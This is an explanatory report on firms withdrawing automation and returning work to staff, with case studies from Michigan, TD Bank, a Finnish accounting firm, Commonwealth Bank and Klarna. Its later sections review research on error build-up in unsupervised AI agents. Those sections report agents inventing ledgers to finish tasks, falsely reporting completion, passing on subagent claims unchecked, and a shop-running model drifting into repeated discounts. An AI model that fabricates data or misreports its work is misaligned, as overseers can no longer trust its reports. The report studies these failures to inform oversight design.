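### The work that people took back

In Michigan, trained staff took over all fraud findings and contacted the claimant or employer when they needed more information. The agreement described in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) also required the agency to send findings by post as well as email, obtain wage records it could match to particular weeks, and delay collection during an appeal. The weekly records matter most for accuracy because so many of the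 staff's own findings had relied on averages. A new state law also required a person to verify any fraud finding.

The CFPB's order barred Bank of America from refusing a report or freezing an account solely because of an automated filter. The bank had to consider all relevant information, including its own records, and let Californians verify their identity at its branches. It also had to provide enough staff and assess what would happen if the number of cardholders rose again. Without enough staff, the bank would have the same reason to replace investigation with a filter during another surge.

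Neither set of changes required the organisation to stop using software to detect fraud, and Michigan kept using MiDAS. The state may have paid up to $8.5 billion on fraudulent claims during the pandemic, according to the Detroit Free Press article *Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency paid up to $8.5B to fraudulent claims*, and the agency had turned off a detection tool called Fraud Manager for a time. The governor then told the agency to use that tool or a similar one consistently to identify claims that needed further review before payment.

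## Why firms withdrew automation and what returning work to staff took

In Michigan and at Bank of America, people took work back after automation had harmed claimants. Firms also withdraw automation when it does not fit their existing systems, costs too much to maintain, or makes customer service worse. Sometimes managers withdraw it for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

Returning the work is much easier for a bank that abandons a trial, because it still has the people who do the job. Nobody may remember how to do the work by hand at a firm that removes reliable software after seven years.

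### Robots that did not fit TD Bank's systems

When a wire payment dropped out of automatic processing at TD Bank, an employee had to repair it by copying information from one system into another. The bank wanted software robots to do this work. Karen Buck, an executive in charge of payment operations, described the project at a payments conference, and *Failing Upward* (Deichler, 2018) reports what she said.

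The bank's process improvement team looked into why payments were dropping out, and Buck's group involved the technology and risk departments early. They soon found that the robots worked badly with the bank's existing systems. Buck said they could have spent a long time fixing this, but other projects were waiting, so they shelved the robots and moved the staff to those projects.

This is a report of one talk by the executive responsible, who presented the project as a useful failure. It omits which systems caused the trouble, how much the bank had spent, and whether the robots ever handled a live payment. Because the bank stopped early, employees were probably still repairing payments by hand, so there was little work to return to them.

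The saving may also have been small. Buck mentioned thousands of wires a day, with a single-digit percentage needing repair and each repair taking perhaps a couple of minutes. If 5 per cent of 5,000 wires needed two minutes each, repairs would take just over eight hours a day, or about one person's time. A long integration project could easily cost more than that, although the bank would also have wanted to spare customers delays, such as Buck's example of someone waiting for a wire while closing a property purchase.

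### The cost of keeping robots running

Robots that work at first can stop working when the applications around them change. In *Burned by the bots*, an undated McKinsey article from the early years of RPA, Edlich and Sohoni report from conversations with dozens of executives that thousands of robots needed maintenance, upgrades and protection against cyberattacks. A new regulation that slightly changed an application form could undo months of work on a robot that was nearly ready.

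Savings were also smaller than firms had projected, because a robot usually takes over part of several people's jobs instead of all of one person's. If a robot did 30 per cent of the work of the imaginary insurer's two reviewers, it would free 96 of their 320 hours a month. The remaining 224 hours would be too much for one person, so the insurer would save nothing on salaries unless it found other work for the freed time.

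Edlich and Sohoni report that several firms put their programmes on hold. Some heads of IT refused to install more robots, including ones that vendors had spent months building. Edlich and Sohoni don't say how many firms did this, or how many removed robots that were already working.

HFS Research's *If RPA is dead, how do we manage the inheritance?* reports, from a 2022 study, that only six in ten automation initiatives met expectations and as many as 60 per cent of the licences firms had bought were unused. Neither figure is a withdrawal rate. An unused licence may have been for a robot that the firm retired or for one it never built.

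Poor robots don't always lead a firm to give up on automation. HFS Research describes Banca Nazionale del Lavoro, an Italian bank that started using robots in 2017 mainly to reduce staff. Their quality fell as the bank added more of them. When the contract came up for renewal, the bank changed its service provider, stopped treating staff cuts as the main goal, and gave the running and the design of robots to separate teams. (The article profiles a vendor whose software the bank uses to manage its robots, so it had every reason to choose a customer that carried on.)

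Both accounts are dated and concern scripted robots. An AI agent might need fewer repairs when applications change, but the firm would still have to recheck the agent's decisions whenever the model, instructions or documents changed.

### Workflow engines that never went live

There seems to be no published account of a bank or insurer withdrawing a working workflow engine and returning its cases to staff. The closest evidence concerns projects that stopped before the engine went into use. *The effectiveness of workflow management systems* (Reijers, Vanderfeesten and van der Aalst, 2016) followed ten Dutch organisations between 2001 and 2012. Together, the organisations planned to run 25 processes on workflow engines. By the end, engines fully supported only seven of these processes, at five of the organisations. The other five had stopped their projects.

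| Organisation | Processes planned | Why the project stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Government agency that collects debts | 1 | The wider automation project ran late and over budget, and came under pressure from the national audit court |
| Health insurer | 7 | New managers replaced those who had started it |
| Insurance intermediary | 3 | The managers changed, and the parent company sold the business |
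| Bank | 3 | A large financial group took over the bank |
| Government agency that grants subsidies | 2 | New managers replaced those who had started it |

Reijers and colleagues conclude that technical problems and disappointing performance were not the main reasons for stopping. New managers may have had unrecorded doubts about the engines, but the forecasts were favourable. In an interim report, Reijers and van der Aalst (2005) had predicted from simulations that the engines would cut the average time from a case's arrival to its completion by 39 to 54 per cent in the health insurer's seven processes and by 26 to 55 per cent in the intermediary's three.

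Not all the forecasts were favourable. The simulation predicted that simple changes to a health insurance policy, such as a new address, would take 9 per cent more staff time, because starting the engine and registering the work would take more time than the engine saved on coordination.

But the engines that went live often did better than the simulations had predicted. A medical insurer that kept its engine cut the average time to accept an application for disability insurance from 45.5 days to 11.8, a fall of 74 per cent compared with a forecast of 15 per cent. The health insurer and the intermediary therefore probably gave up gains when they stopped.

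An organisation may also keep its automation even though service gets worse. At a home care agency, the new process for changing personnel records required approval from managers, who often forgot to look at their screens. The average change took 16.9 days instead of 9.4, and one waited nearly six weeks. But staff time per change fell from about 23 minutes to six, and the agency considered this worth the delay.

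Staff can also abandon an engine that the organisation still officially uses. At one municipality, employees handled many appeals outside the engine and used it only to sign off the finished work, which made its records of how long people spent on appeals unreliable. Managers were surprised to learn this from the researchers, and then enforced proper use.

### An accounting firm that removed reliable software

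The fullest account of a withdrawal is of a Finnish firm with almost 1,000 employees that did accounting for other companies. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues first described the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and returned to it with more interviews in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). They call the firm AccComp to keep it anonymous.

AccComp's accountants kept records of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, cars and machinery. Companies spread the cost of these assets over several years, which is called depreciation. In Finland, a company's depreciation can differ between its accounts and its tax return, and accountants have to track the difference. If a client wrote off $10,000 a year on a machine in its accounts but $20,000 for tax, the gap would be $30,000 after three years and hard to explain without records from each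 year.

According to the 2023 paper, AccComp introduced specialised software for this in 2008. The 2018 paper says the firm used it for over a decade. Accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method. The software calculated the figures for the accounts and the tax return, and produced a report that looked like the tax office's own form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. Its maker updated it when the law changed.

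The software worked very well and the accountants liked it, but managers removed it in 2015. They wanted one accounting system for the whole firm, which would be simpler and more efficient to run. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to calculate depreciation in Excel. The managers hadn't realised how much the old software did or how heavily the accountants depended on it.

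The accountants had been able to request features for the new system, but they didn't know about the function that recorded the differences between the accounts and the tax figures, so they couldn't ask for it. One remembered talk of a "luxury feature" that the project had left out, which turned out to be this function. After the change, nobody recorded the differences, and the new system didn't alert anyone that this work was missing.

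The problem came to light when clients and the tax office asked why figures in the balance sheets didn't match. The papers differ on how long it took to come to light, from some months to two years. One accountant said they hadn't even known the old software did this, or that somebody had to do it.

### What it took to recover

AccComp first had to call in consultants from the software's maker, who used an Excel model to trace the missing differences and produced correct tax reports. The firm had also lost its main expert, the employee it had made responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others. That employee disliked the decision to remove the software and left soon afterwards.

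The accountants then had to learn to do the work themselves. They could still open old client records in an offline copy of the software, so they compared its results with their own calculations. They also copied its forms into Excel to work out its rules. They read regulations, asked colleagues in other departments and wrote manuals for difficult cases. AccComp held workshops on example cases and made outside courses compulsory.

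By mid-2017, about two years after AccComp removed the software, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. The extra work had also changed some jobs. One accountant who had mainly done ordinary bookkeeping now spent most of her time on fixed assets, and disliked it. The firm later tried to automate some of the more repetitive work in the new system.

AccComp was lucky that the software's maker was still in business and willing to help, that the old records were still readable, and that the rules were regular enough to work out from a form. A firm that withdrew an AI agent might not be able to recover the agent's rules this way, because a language model may not apply the same rule to every case. The imaginary insurer should therefore keep the evidence and reasons for each decision in its own records.

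Besides skill, the insurer would need more staff. If it withdrew its agent, the two reviewers could decide 1,280 claims in the first month, and the other 8,720 would wait. Reviewing every claim would require nearly 16 people, or more than 31 if new staff took twice as long. The insurer would do better to return one type of claim to staff at a time. The 300 claims with foreign receipts, for example, would take 75 hours a month, and the agent could keep handling the others while the insurer hired and trained people.

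### Reliance, complacency and loss of skill

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill as a loop. Fixed-asset accounting is tedious, and accountants can make it easier by practising until they are fast, which takes a long time, or by relying on software, which helps immediately. If the software is reliable, they have little reason to check it, so they pay less attention and gradually lose the skill. The work then becomes harder to do by hand, and they depend on the software even more.

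A similar loop affects the organisation. The software saves time and causes no visible problems, so managers see no reason to enforce training, which gives employees even less reason to maintain their knowledge. AccComp encouraged most of its accountants to attend outside courses but did not require it, and it never tested what they knew about fixed assets.

| What accountants needed to do | What happened while the software was in use |
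|---|---|
| Follow how the figures came about | They rarely opened the software's explanations |
| Keep their knowledge up to date | One employee took outside courses, and another accountant often stopped listening in internal training |
| Check the results | They sent reports to the tax office without further checks, and one copied the software's suggested answers when the office had questions |

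The software's explanations were meant to help users understand it, but in the researchers' model they also increased reliance on it, because accountants felt reassured that they could look up an explanation if they needed one. An insurer that adds a written explanation to each of its agent's decisions could likewise find that reviewers rely more on the agent. To prevent this, it would have to make reviewers use the explanations, for example by asking them to find the wrong step in a planted test case.

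The loop fits the interviews well, but the interviews can't establish that reliance on the software caused the loss of skill. The 2023 paper draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, and the first study found only three who had worked with both the old software and its replacement. Nobody had tested the accountants' skills before the software arrived, and people described their earlier habits from memory. One of those three had never done fixed-asset accounting by hand, so the software may have kept her from learning a skill rather than eroding one. Professional accountants whom the researchers later consulted found the model relevant and easy to understand, but their opinions did not test its causal claims.

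It is also debatable whether AccComp should have preserved the skill. The 2018 paper questions the skill's value if the work is becoming more automated anyway, and the accounting manager said that manual fixed-asset work took almost all of the profit. Firms don't normally train people to do what a calculator does. But AccComp's accountants were still legally responsible for the reports they sent to the tax office, and they couldn't take real responsibility for figures they didn't understand. The firm also depended on the software's maker, which could have raised its prices or closed.

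Keeping staff in practice need not cost much. If the insurer's two reviewers each decided 40 ordinary claims a month without seeing the agent's proposal, the work would take 20 hours a month in total and cost $1,600. The insurer could also check the agent's accuracy by comparing its decisions with the reviewers'.

### Job cuts at Commonwealth Bank

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a plan to cut jobs, apparently without withdrawing the software behind it. In July 2025 it announced plans to cut 45 customer service roles after introducing a voice bot. The bot sorts incoming calls, according to Crozier's (2025) *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. The 45 roles were half of the 90 job cuts the bank announced that month, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*.

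The bank said the bot had reduced the number of calls, but the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says calls were rising, and managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

In August the bank reversed the decision. It told Information Age that its original assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised to the 45 employees, who could keep their jobs, move within the bank or leave with a payment. The union said managers admitted they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months. The bank also conceded that workloads had risen, according to a newspaper report relayed in *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts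 after Fair Work challenge* (2025).

The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. Suppose customers make 10,000 calls a month and a bot handles 10 per cent of them, leaving 9,000 for staff. If the total rises to 12,000, staff answer 10,800, which is more than they did before the bot arrived, even though the bot now handles 1,200. A firm deciding on job cuts should therefore consider how much work remains for people, including in busy months, as well as how much the bot does.

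Reports from August 2025 don't suggest that the bank switched off the bot. There seems to be no public account of what had happened to the bot or the 45 employees by 2026.

### Klarna's return to human customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total. Fortune (2024) reports that Klarna also said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna stopped hiring for more than a year, and its workforce shrank from 5,000 to 3,800 in one year as people left.

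In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had played too large a part in how the company organised its customer service, and that "what you end up having is lower quality", Finextra reports. He wanted customers to always be able to reach a person. Klarna began a trial in which customer service agents could work from home and choose their own hours.

Klarna's trial started with two people (Fortune, 2025). The company hoped that agents like these would eventually replace the few thousand it used through outside companies, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Much of the plan was therefore to replace some human agents with others. heise online's *After AI offensive* reports that Siemiatkowski still expected Klarna's workforce to fall from 3,000 to 2,500 by the end of the year. He described the trial as a shift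 in priorities rather than a reversal on AI (Tech.co, *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul*).

The chatbot still handled two-thirds of enquiries at the time. A Klarna spokesperson told CX Dive that response times had improved by 82 per cent since its launch and that repeat issues had fallen by 25 per cent. These figures measure speed and repeat contact, not whether customers got a good answer, so although they appear to conflict with Siemiatkowski's remark about lower quality, they do not disprove it. A customer who gave up after a useless reply would not count as a repeat issue. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the bot, found that it recited documents and quickly passed him to human support.

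Klarna said in 2025 that it would use people for VIP service and leave easy questions to AI. By early 2026, it said its AI assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, a secondary source. If both accounts are right, Klarna expanded its automation after the supposed reversal. The important detail for oversight would be whether an ordinary customer with a difficult problem could still reach a person, and how long it took.

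### Withdrawals that go unreported

Firms have good reasons to advertise successful automation. Klarna told its shareholders about the 700 agents, and an RPA vendor sponsored the favourable study of Xchanging. But a firm that withdraws software may have to admit that it wasted money or that its staff can no longer do their jobs. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues discovered AccComp's problem by accident, during interviews about automation in general. The dispute at Commonwealth Bank became public because a union pursued it.

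Researchers have also paid little attention to withdrawals. *Rolling Back to Manual Work* (2022) drew on interviews with managers and found that robots did not always have the effect firms expected. The managers all considered RPA efficient, even though people sometimes had to replace a robot. Artur Modliński, who led the research, said that the literature had not previously described robots' work returning to people, according to Science in Poland's *Scientists investigate trend of people taking over jobs of robots*. The first paper on AccComp had described something similar four years earlier, though with accounting software instead of robots.

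This makes it impossible to estimate from published cases how often firms withdraw automation. Suppose 100 firms automate a process and half later withdraw the automation. If 20 of the successful firms publish their results but only two of the others do, 91 per cent of published cases will be successes, although the true success rate is 50 per cent.

The Dutch study is more informative because Reijers and colleagues recruited organisations before anyone knew how the projects would turn out, so they could count the projects that failed. The sample was small, the organisations volunteered, and the technology is now old, so the 28 per cent of processes that went fully live is not a forecast for AI agents. But a firm considering an agent can use the same approach by asking the vendor for every customer that signed up in a particular year, instead of a list of satisfied ones, and phoning those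 that have stopped using the product.

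## How errors build up when nobody corrects an agent's work

A long task gives an agent many chances to make a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of earlier steps, the chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ. At 99 per cent per step, an agent finishes a 20-step task without error 82 per cent of the time, and a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

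n = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

The last column of the table uses s = 50 per cent.

| Success rate per step | 20 steps without error | 100 steps without error | Length at which half of all runs contain an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 steps |

An improvement from 99 to 99.9 per cent accuracy per step would hardly show in a test of single steps, but it lets the agent handle tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. Short tests can also make an agent look more reliable than it would be on longer tasks. Suppose the imaginary insurer's agent gets 99 per cent of steps right, and a phone claim takes five steps while a water claim takes 20. It would handle 95 per cent of phone claims without error but only 82 per cent of water claims, so a manager who had tested it only on phone claims would overestimate how well it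 handles water claims.

### Repairs and knock-on errors

The formula assumes that an agent never repairs a mistake, but an agent that mistypes a policy number and gets no results will often try again. If it repairs 80 per cent of its errors, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent per step, and it completes 82 per cent of 100-step tasks instead of 37 per cent.

Some errors also do no harm. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) uses a similar formula for agents that pass information to one another, but concedes that the formula is too harsh because an agent can usually tolerate one wrong fact. The insurer's agent can misspell the plumber's name and still pay the right amount.

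But one error can also lead to others. Suppose that after its first mistake an agent gets 10 per cent of the remaining steps wrong, because it is now working from false information. The chance of a flawless 100-step run is still 37 per cent, but the average number of errors per run rises from 1 to about 4.3. A person who corrected the first error would prevent most of the others.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models get worse after making mistakes. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked the model to keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The researchers then edited the conversation history to vary the number of errors in the model's past answers. The more errors the history contained, the less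 accurate the model was at turn 100. The researchers suggest that models learn in training to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so a history full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely.

Models that reason before they answer did not have this problem. The best of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. An agent built on such a model can still make mistakes if its files contain a false fact. For example, if the files give the wrong policy, the agent can reason carefully and still make the wrong payment.

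Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, used a task closer to agent work, in which the agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting each link to find the next. GPT-4o-mini completed every chain with four links but only 7 per cent of those with 16. DeepSeek-V3's success rate fell from 100 to 27 per cent. Across the study's long runs, average accuracy per step dropped from 58 per cent in the first third of the run to 44 per cent in the last.

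The study tested small or older models on artificial tasks, and its projections for real work are unreliable. Mittal predicts 42 per cent success on eight-step tasks from an average accuracy of 0.61 per step, but multiplying 0.61 across eight steps gives only 2 per cent.

### Documents that models edit repeatedly

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) of Microsoft Research measured what happens to a document when a model edits it many times and nobody checks the result. They collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation, and wrote editing tasks that a model could reverse. In one task, the model splits an organisation's ledger into files by type of expense, then merges them back into one ledger in date order.

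If the model makes no mistakes, the final ledger matches the original, so the researchers could score each pair of edits without paying experts to write correct answers. They ran ten pairs in a row (20 edits) and compared the document with the original after each pair. For each field, they wrote a program that compares the content and ignores harmless differences, such as 200 g of butter becoming 0.2 kg.

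| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with at least one critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The full study covers 19 models, which lost half their score on average. Gemini's final score is close to the 82 per cent that the formula gives for 20 steps at 99 per cent each, but its documents decayed unevenly rather than by 1 per cent per edit. The models preserved the document almost perfectly in most rounds, then lost 10 points or more in a single round. These critical failures account for about 80 per cent of the damage.

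A reviewer who checks only one edit will probably see a good one, and a model's early results are a poor predictor of its later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20. The damage was also harder to see in the stronger models, which mostly left content in place but got it wrong. Weaker models mostly deleted content, leaving a gap that a reader may notice.

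GPT-5.4 scored lower with longer documents, irrelevant files, tools and more edits. Its final score was about 91 for documents of 1,000 tokens and 60 for documents of 10,000. Removing irrelevant files from the task raised its score from 71.5 to 77.8. Giving it tools to read and write files and run code lowered the score to 68.3, perhaps because it had more text to process and still rewrote many files by hand. After 100 edits, its score was below 60 and still falling.

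Python code was the exception, since 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro met the researchers' standard for readiness, a final score of at least 98, in only 11 of the 52 fields.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* later described the benchmark as a stress test that used a simple tool setup and did not measure whether the models completed useful work. Microsoft adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools. That is plausible, but the company sells such systems and gives no figures for the reduction.

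### Results for stronger models

Models are improving quickly at this kind of work. Laban and colleagues note that GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 came out 16 months apart. There seem to be no published results on this test for the strongest models of autumn 2026, and those models' results on other long tasks vary widely.

The benchmarking firm Signal65 reports that Claude Fable 5.1 completed 276 of 280 agent jobs, with no credit for partly finished work. When the documents did not contain the answer to a question, the model invented one 0.7 per cent of the time, compared with 7.6 per cent for Claude Opus 5. But Fable 5.1 scores only 47.1 per cent on a test of following long company policies, according to a ranking on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* site, where Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 52.3 per cent. On long legal assignments, the top score Surge AI reports is 41.4 per cent, by GPT 6.2 Astra.

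Surge AI sells data to AI developers, so it has a reason to publish tests that models fail. Even so, a gap of about 50 points for one model suggests that the type of work matters as much as the choice of model. The insurer's claims involve both reading documents and following a long policy, so the insurer couldn't predict its results from either score.

### Wealth management with short and detailed instructions

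Milsom's (2025) master's dissertation at the University of Edinburgh, *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, tested an agent running on GPT-4o on 12 office tasks in a simulated firm. One task was to compare the beneficiaries in a trust deed with those in the firm's customer database. Each task had two versions. The "high autonomy" version described the desired outcome and left most of the method to the agent, while the "low autonomy" version also specified details such as sources, calculation rules and file names. No person supervised the agent in either version, so the comparison is about instructions, not human oversight.

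| | High autonomy | Low autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks fully completed | 2 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Checkpoints passed | 24 of 49 | 34 of 49 |
| Average number of steps | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| Average cost per task | $0.137 | $0.124 |

Most of the improvement came from tasks where the agent had previously failed to open the files. The detailed version included an instruction to use copies on the agent's own computer, so the agent got easier access as well as clearer instructions. The detailed version made no difference on three tasks that depended on chat messages, calendars or other office systems. The test used 12 tasks and one older model, so the figures are only suggestive.

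When the agent could not reach a client's records, it sometimes invented a ledger or a balance and used it to complete the task. The resulting report could be neatly formatted and its arithmetic correct, even though the money it listed did not exist. A clerk who couldn't open the file would probably have asked a colleague for it.

### A taxonomy of failures

In 2025 Cemri and colleagues published MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, with 14 types in three groups. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes MAST's data as more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven agent frameworks. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives each group's share of failures in a smaller set of just over 200 runs: 42 per cent concerned the specification of the system, 37 per cent misalignment between agents, and 21 per cent checking.

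*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists rates for individual types. Several of them correspond to patterns that recur in unattended work:

| Pattern | Related MAST failures and their rates |
|---|---|
| A wrong assumption that nobody questions | Failing to ask for clarification (6.8%) |
| A false report of completion | Stopping too early (6.2%); missing or incomplete checks (8.2%) |
| Drift from the goal | Leaving the assigned task (7.4%); losing the conversation history (2.8%) |
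| Approval of flawed work | Incorrect checks (9.1%) |

The match is only approximate, because an agent can stop too early and admit it. The rates also measure each type's share of failures, not how often tasks fail.

Later taxonomies have narrower aims. One, which *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* attributes to Greyling, sorts failures by which part of the surrounding software an engineer should repair. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers messages between agents and is meant for detecting trouble early. It allows several labels for each run, since one failure can have several causes.

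### Assumptions that nobody questions

An agent that lacks a fact may fill the gap with a plausible one and then treat it as settled. *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026) found that when GPT-5.5 was asked where information came from, it gave believable but wrong identifiers, such as the wrong record of a change to a programming language. The model also produced calendar files that looked valid but booked people when they were busy. In tests of whether agents ask for help, they often fail to ask even when somebody could answer.

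Assumptions can also come from another agent or an earlier run. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) gave models notes with an outdated conclusion. When the models also had a current note with supporting evidence, the stronger ones followed that instead. Without the current note, reliance on the outdated conclusion ranged from 69 to 97 per cent, and accuracy fell by 33 to 78 percentage points. The models were small, and larger ones may rely less on outdated notes. But the tested models tended to follow the outdated note even though they had the basic evidence, which suggests that a stronger model's ability to reject an outdated conclusion may depend on somebody having supplied a correction.

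At the insurer, an agent might record that a customer's policy excludes water damage. If she then upgrades her policy and nobody updates the note, the agent that handles her next claim may refuse it without opening the new policy. The engine can reduce this risk by giving each note a date and a source, and by making the agent read the current policy before it refuses a claim.

### False reports of completion

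Agents sometimes report that they have finished when they haven't. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined false claims in agents' reports on programming work and found that 235 of them, or 69.3 per cent, overstated success. The largest group, 110 claims, described unfinished work as complete. In another 71, the agent said the software would handle a condition that it did not. In 56, the agent completed a step or passed a limited check and concluded that the whole thing worked.

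One agent merged some code changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the changes to the wrong place, so the contributor's request still did not include them. The tests were real, but they did not check where the code was uploaded. The insurer's agent could similarly calculate the right payment, send it to a bank account from an old claim, and report that it had paid the policyholder.

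According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic now scores its models for false claims of completion, and OpenAI lists overclaiming among the misaligned behaviours of GPT-5.6. An agent can also delegate part of its work to another agent, called a subagent, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Someone who reads only the final summary may therefore see an unchecked claim that has passed through two models.

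False claims about what an agent did are easier to catch than most factual errors, because the evidence is usually in the agent's own records. If an agent reports that it phoned a plumber but its log contains no call, software can flag the contradiction without understanding the claim.

### Drift from the goal

Over a long run, an agent can make choices that each seem reasonable but together lead away from what the firm wanted. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is a well-known example. Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model's goal was to make a profit, and it chose products, set prices and talked to customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees.

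Customers repeatedly talked the agent into giving discounts. When an employee pointed out that an employee discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were employees, the agent agreed and said it would stop. Within days it was offering discounts again. The shop lost money. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. Each customer asked for something specific, and nobody in the conversation argued for protecting the shop's profit.

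Agents can also drift because software often shortens the record of their earlier steps. Mittal found that when the record was shorter, success fell faster as the number of steps grew. In a benchmark of 210 document tasks, *DocOps* (2026) likewise found that agents did substantially worse when they had to keep track of a document's state over many steps.

These results show agents losing track of their work, which is not quite the same as changing their aims, and the shop is a single case. Drift is hard to measure because it can happen without any single decision being clearly wrong. If the insurer's agent slowly became more generous to policyholders who complained, a reviewer might still approve every payment in the sample. The insurer would do better to track overall figures, such as the average payment for a cracked screen or the share of refusals that the agent reverses after a complaint.

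### Models that approve flawed work

One remedy is to have a second model check the first. Anthropic tried something similar in the second phase of *Project Vend*, when it gave the shopkeeper newer models and better tools and added an agent in the role of chief executive. The shop did much better, and discounts fell sharply. But the chief executive still approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Like the shopkeeper, it was a Claude model, so it may have had the same tendency to please. Anthropic gave more credit for the improvement to procedures, such as making the shopkeeper look up costs before it quoted a price.

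A checker can also fail by looking only at the form of the work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain in which later agents received no real evidence from earlier ones but still produced a confident probability. In another case, agents criticised one another's answers until a correct minority view disappeared. Adding more agents of the same kind would probably have strengthened the majority.

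Even a strong model can judge damage poorly. When Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare the edited documents with the originals, its scores explained at most a quarter of the variation in their own measure of damage. The model had both versions, which the insurer's reviewers usually wouldn't have.

### Whether automated checks can replace people

Automated checks can replace much of the correction that people would otherwise do. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026), models wrote clinical notes from 250 consultations. Software checked each note and returned it for revision if it failed.

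| Model | Notes accepted without revision | Accepted after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 26.8% | 83.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.8% | 98.4% |

For the small model, this reduced rejected notes from 183 to 42 and serious invented facts from 26 to 6. However, the models revised the notes until the checker accepted them, so a high acceptance rate could mean only that they had learned to satisfy it. The researchers therefore also compared the notes with reference notes that the checker had never used. A firm that reports its agent's pass rate on its own checks should likewise compare the agent's work with a sample that people have reviewed.

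The most dependable checks test the actual result instead of relying on the agent's report. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) recorded 21 false reports of completion in one set of unchecked runs. In other runs, the system accepted a report only after it had observed the required result. If the result was missing, the agent got up to three rounds to fix it within about two minutes, and otherwise the task ended as unverified. The insurer's engine could similarly check the bank's records to see whether a payment of $180 had reached the policyholder's account. This would catch a payment that was never sent, but not one that the policy didn't cover.

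For the ledger in the document study, software could compare the total before and after each edit. This would catch a missing entry, which changes the total, but not an entry under the wrong type of expense. Whoever designs the check has to know beforehand which mistakes matter, and even a long list of tests can omit the important one, as happened with the 225 tests that the coding agent passed.

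Checks also reject good work. In *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), a benchmark of edits to office files, one check failed an agent for entering the exact approved figure because the reference answer was rounded. Another may have failed an agent for stating an exclusion without using the expected phrase. Each false rejection either costs the insurer $20 for a review or leads the agent to replace a correct answer with a wrong one that passes.

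As with Citibank's three approvers, a second model adds little if it shares the first one's mistake. Suppose the insurer's agent makes 100 wrong decisions a month and a checker misses 30 per cent of them at random. If a shared misunderstanding causes half of the errors, the checker misses all 50 of those and about 15 of the rest, so about 65 errors get through instead of 30.

| Type of checker | Errors left after one check | After two checks |
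|---|---|---|
| Errors independent of the agent's | 30 | 9 |
| Same misunderstanding behind half of the errors | 65 | About 55 |

A second check removes most of the remaining errors in the first case and few in the second. For example, the agent and the checker might both have instructions that exclude gradual water damage but omit the exception for hidden leaks. Both would wrongly refuse claims covered by that exception, and the firm's records would show two approvals for each refusal. Using a model from another developer wouldn't help, because the error is in the instructions.

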